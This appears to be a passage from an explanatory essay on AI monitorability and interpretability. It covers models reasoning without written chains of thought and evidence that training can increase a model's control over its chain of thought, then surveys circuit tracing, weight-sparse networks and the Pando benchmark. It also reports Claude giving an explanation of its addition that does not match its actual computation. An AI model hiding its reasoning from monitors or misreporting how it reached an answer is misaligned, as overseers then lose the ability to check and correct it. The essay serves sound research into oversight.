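Models also need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks than before. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published measurements of the difficulty of mathematics problems that models could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

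These times are estimates of difficulty, and a model may find some long problems easy. But the jump matters for METR's argument, because a model like Astra might not need to write out its steps to use a clue, even where a 2025 model did.

AISI uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) includes evidence from actions and outputs as well as reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

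OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability. The first is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought. This improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the network's design. The second is how well a model can control the content of its chain of thought when asked. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this ability.

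The second finding is less reassuring than an OpenAI report from March of the same year, which found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought and became worse at it with longer reasoning and with further training after the first stage. The two results need not conflict, since different training can have different effects, but the earlier one is no longer a safe basis for optimism. The November study acknowledges that its measures are imperfect but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

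People were already arguing about Astra in September. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. The post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which describes the model and its tests, as reporting that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. A year earlier, Pachocki had co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which warned of this. The paper called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it.

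### What it may cost to keep the reasoning readable

So far, chains of thought have been an unusual exception to the trade-off between explainability and performance. A hospital that chooses an additive model may give up some accuracy for readability, but a developer that trains a model to write out its reasoning gets both better answers and a readable text. This is because the model uses the text to reach its answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only the model's actions and final output.

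The arrangement lasts only as long as writing in plain language remains the best way for the model to reason. Preserving it also requires restraint in training. A company could easily reward a model for chains of thought that are shorter, clearer or more polite, and customers would probably like them better. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI has committed not to train the reasoning of its leading models directly in this way, because the text might then no longer reflect how the model reached its answer.

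It is also hard to avoid grading chains of thought. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally done so while training some of its models. It investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern he would otherwise have had.

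The larger loss in performance may come from limiting the models themselves. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize the systems. The principle is attractive, but if OpenAI's findings hold, following it would mean giving up a lot of performance. A developer can reject a network design that lets a model do more of its reasoning out of sight, but it can hardly give up making the model better at predicting text, since that helps with nearly everything the model does.

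## Reading the computation inside a language model

If language models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, anyone who wants to follow that reasoning will have to find it in the network itself. Researchers call this *mechanistic interpretability*.

While a network processes a text, each neuron produces a number, its *activation*. Whoever runs the model can easily record all the activations, but they are hard to interpret because one neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for *internal features*, patterns of activation that each correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. These are different from input features, such as an applicant's income. A *circuit* is a set of neurons or internal features, with the connections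 between them, that does a particular job. A circuit that people could follow from a question to its answer would be a line of reasoning, and it would be faithful because it is part of the computation.

### How Anthropic traces an answer

Anthropic published its method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024.

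The researchers begin by building a more readable copy of part of the network. Claude's layers have two main components: attention moves information between words, and groups of neurons process the information at each word. The team trained a second network to reproduce the output of the neurons using internal features, only a few of which are active at once. Training makes this total as small as possible:

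(error in reproducing the neurons' output) + λ × (penalty for active features).

λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for simplicity, as it does in Rudin's rule lists. The version for Claude has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active at each token. People label a feature by reading passages where it is active.

On a smaller test model, the best copy chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts that left out the easiest cases. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore reuse the original model's attention and add *error nodes*, which make up the difference between the copy and the original. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

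Next comes a graph of influences. In the corrected copy, everything that feeds into a feature adds up, and each contribution is

influence of A on B = activation of A × weight of the connection from A to B.

B becomes active if the total exceeds its threshold. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" has a threshold of 3 and receives 2 from a Texas feature and 1.5 from a feature for naming a capital. The total of 3.5 activates it, though neither contribution would have been enough alone. An *attribution graph* links the words of the prompt to the output through many such sums. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the least influential parts, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

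The graph describes the corrected copy, which may reach Claude's output by a different route. The researchers therefore test the graph on Claude by suppressing or replacing a group of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

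The graph contains two routes from Dallas to Austin. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to favour "Austin". The shorter route links Dallas directly to Austin.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

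The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because damaging a network would be unlikely to produce the correct capital of another state. It shows that if the network had represented California instead of Texas at the intermediate step, it would have answered Sacramento. But it doesn't show how much of the usual answer comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut, so a diagram of only the longer route would be accurate but leave out part of the cause.

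### How Claude adds 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main parallel paths. One estimates the sum as near 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the sum's last digit, 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the estimate can be off by several and the answer will still be correct.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. Claude's explanation justifies the answer, but it describes the method taught in school, not the one the network used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Claude gave its answer before the explanation,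 so the written steps could not have helped produce it, whereas steps in a chain of thought can.

Interventions mostly supported the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98, as though both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Other researchers have also found that language models add by combining rough estimates with rules about digits, which makes the graph's general account more credible.

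### What the graphs leave out

These examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small part of what the model did. According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. A modern chain of thought can be thousands of words long.

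Reusing the original model's attention leaves a large gap, because the graph shows what information moved between words but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Claude answered B because some features marked B as the correct option. It didn't show how Claude had identified 1945 as correct, which is what most people would want to know.

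In another case, Claude refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace the refusal back to the request. The graphs also omit inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature being switched off. For example, Claude has features for declining to answer, which familiar names suppress.

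Later work may fill some of these gaps. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that tracing can work directly on a model's neurons, which would remove the need for an imperfect copy. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that makes a model's attention orders of magnitude sparser after training, which simplifies the attention part of the graph.

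### Removing most of a network's connections

Anthropic's method explains a model that has already been trained, so it leaves the model's performance intact but gives an imperfect explanation. Researchers at OpenAI instead trained networks to be easier to interpret from the start.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. With so few connections per neuron, a network is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

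The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, a search program removed as much of the network as it could while keeping performance at a set standard, freezing each removed part at its average activation. The standard was usually a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about 86%.

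The parts that remained formed the circuit for that task, and the team measured interpretability by the number of connections in it. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, or *dense*, model that predicted code equally well.

A person can follow the whole circuit for closing a string, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark. A later attention component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

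Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages their number over all the tokens so far. In a list of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the network can distinguish them. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than one bracket in the short list. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and both it and dense models of similar ability did.

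Predicting an unfamiliar mistake is a much harder test of understanding than those used in most experiments with explanations. But the team interpreted only three circuits in detail, chose them because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. It could only partly interpret the third, which tracks a variable's type.

### What the readable networks cost

Gao and colleagues compared the size of a model's circuits with its general ability to predict code. Among models with the same total number of weights, counting those set to zero, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse.

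When the network grew but the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, both its predictions and its interpretability improved. This makes sense because a larger network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron needs fewer of them. A developer could therefore recover the lost performance by making the network bigger.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At that rate, matching a dense model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way. Instead, they hope to reach roughly the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for patterns that larger dense models share.

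The team also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. If bridges work for larger models, people could study a readable sparse model while using a more efficient dense one, but they would have to check that the two work the same way.

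A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists the extra computing power and the difficulty of going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as obstacles. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) is more encouraging. It limits the number of neurons active at once instead of the number of weights, and finds that a moderately wider network can make up for the performance lost to extreme sparsity.

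### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

The search program looks for a small circuit that does the task, which may not be the circuit the full network uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 replication, confirmed this problem. As in the original work, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the author also gave the search a nonsense task, in which the right word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" word more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned the task.

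A second test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In all the examples used for the search, the two people were of opposite sexes. A circuit could succeed on these examples by matching the first person's sex, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's, which fails when both people are the same sex. In same-sex examples, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it could not have been relying on the wrong rule. But many of the search's 77 successful runs found a circuit that relied on it.

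This is a serious criticism of the search, though not of sparse training, as the author says. It applies less directly to the original circuits, because the replication removed nodes by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. The author suspects that the original method is more faithful but produces larger circuits. Gao and colleagues also checked that the full model did badly without the nodes in a circuit, which shows that the nodes matter, but not that they do the same job in the full model as in the circuit.

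In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid the search by studying one weight at a time. They remove a weight, record where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to describe those places. They then restore the weight only where the description applies. The description passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers no more than 25%, and the description applies to no more than half of the text.

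On new text, about 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a short description that reliably passed, compared with about 10% for another sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make the parts of a network more readable, not just the circuits that a search program picks out. However, most of the sampled weights had no short description that passed.

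### Whether looking inside beats asking

Reading a model's computation is worthwhile only if it reveals something that people couldn't learn more easily by asking the model or watching its answers. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 models, using rules that the researchers knew because they had built them into the models.

Each model was a copy of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, trained to answer yes or no from ten items of information, for example about a car or a film. A decision tree that used between one and four of the items determined the right answer. A third of the models also learned to give true reasons for their answers, a third learned to give false reasons that cited only items the tree did not use, and the rest learned to give no reasons.

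A stronger language model, GPT-5.1, then received ten inputs with a model's answers and tried to work out the rule. In most versions of the test, it also got the model's stated reasons or the output of one interpretability tool. Another language model applied the proposed rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often the resulting predictions matched the model's answers.

| Extra information | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
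|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

*Gradients* measure how much a small change in the network's representation of each item would affect the answer, and RelP is a more refined method of the same kind. Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Asking the model for its reasons worked best when those reasons were true. Otherwise, RelP worked best, and circuit tracing did no better than the ten examples alone. The most useful tools produced a simple attribution for each input rather than a map of the steps between input and answer.

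RelP's results were about the same whether or not the model was truthful, which would help an auditor who doesn't know whether it is. If these figures held elsewhere, relying on stated reasons would beat RelP only if more than about 70% of the models that gave reasons gave true ones.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

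0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

I is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much information W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. The gain can't be negative, because a perfect predictor could ignore the tool. If the stated reasons already give the whole rule, the tool adds no information, so I and the gain are both zero.

The bound is loose unless I is close to zero. Even 0.02 nats, far less than the 0.69 nats in a fair coin toss, allows a gain of up to √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The bound therefore mainly explains why a fair test has to control what people could learn by asking, and it doesn't explain why circuit tracing failed.

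The failure might be partly due to GPT-5.1, which had to interpret complicated output. The bound assumes a reader who uses the information perfectly, but predictions for the truthful models were slightly worse with circuit tracing than without it. The study also used existing tracing tools for Gemma instead of building new ones for the 720 altered models, so those tools may have missed what the extra training added. Zhong and colleagues reply that the test was otherwise easy, with short rules and clearly labelled inputs. This is a fair reason to worry about harder cases, though the result is weak evidence about whether circuit tracing can find intermediate steps such as Texas.

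### Circuits that are faithful but too large to follow

Even a complete and perfectly faithful circuit might be too large to be useful to a person. Lindsey and colleagues write that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could apparently describe Claude's mechanisms faithfully. Gao and colleagues expect extremely large circuits for complex behaviour, and accept that some behaviour may have no simple description. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the forum post in which lead author leogao (2025) announced the work, wrote that the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than a few neurons.

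Ameisen and colleagues' figures for one prompt asking for an acronym show how much a readable graph can leave out. Their completeness score measures roughly how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining features account for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could study 27 nodes in an afternoon, but those nodes leave more than 40% of that input unexplained, and the example was only an acronym. A circuit for a loan decision would probably be much larger. Sending all of it to someone like CK would fail the European court's test for the same reason that sending a complex formula would.

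But people can learn something from a circuit without reading all of it. An engineer at a bank could look for features that represent an applicant's surname, suppress them, and see whether the decision changes. Before giving a customer a short explanation, the bank could also test it this way and use the circuit as evidence for it. If the bank said it refused a loan because of a short work history, changing the features for work history should change the decision.

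But as with the pneumonia networks, such tests find only the problems someone thinks to check for. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

Gao and colleagues suggest that researchers may need AI systems to make sense of the largest circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim already use a language model to describe single weights, and test every description by intervening in the network. A summary of a whole circuit would need similar tests, because it would also be a post hoc explanation.
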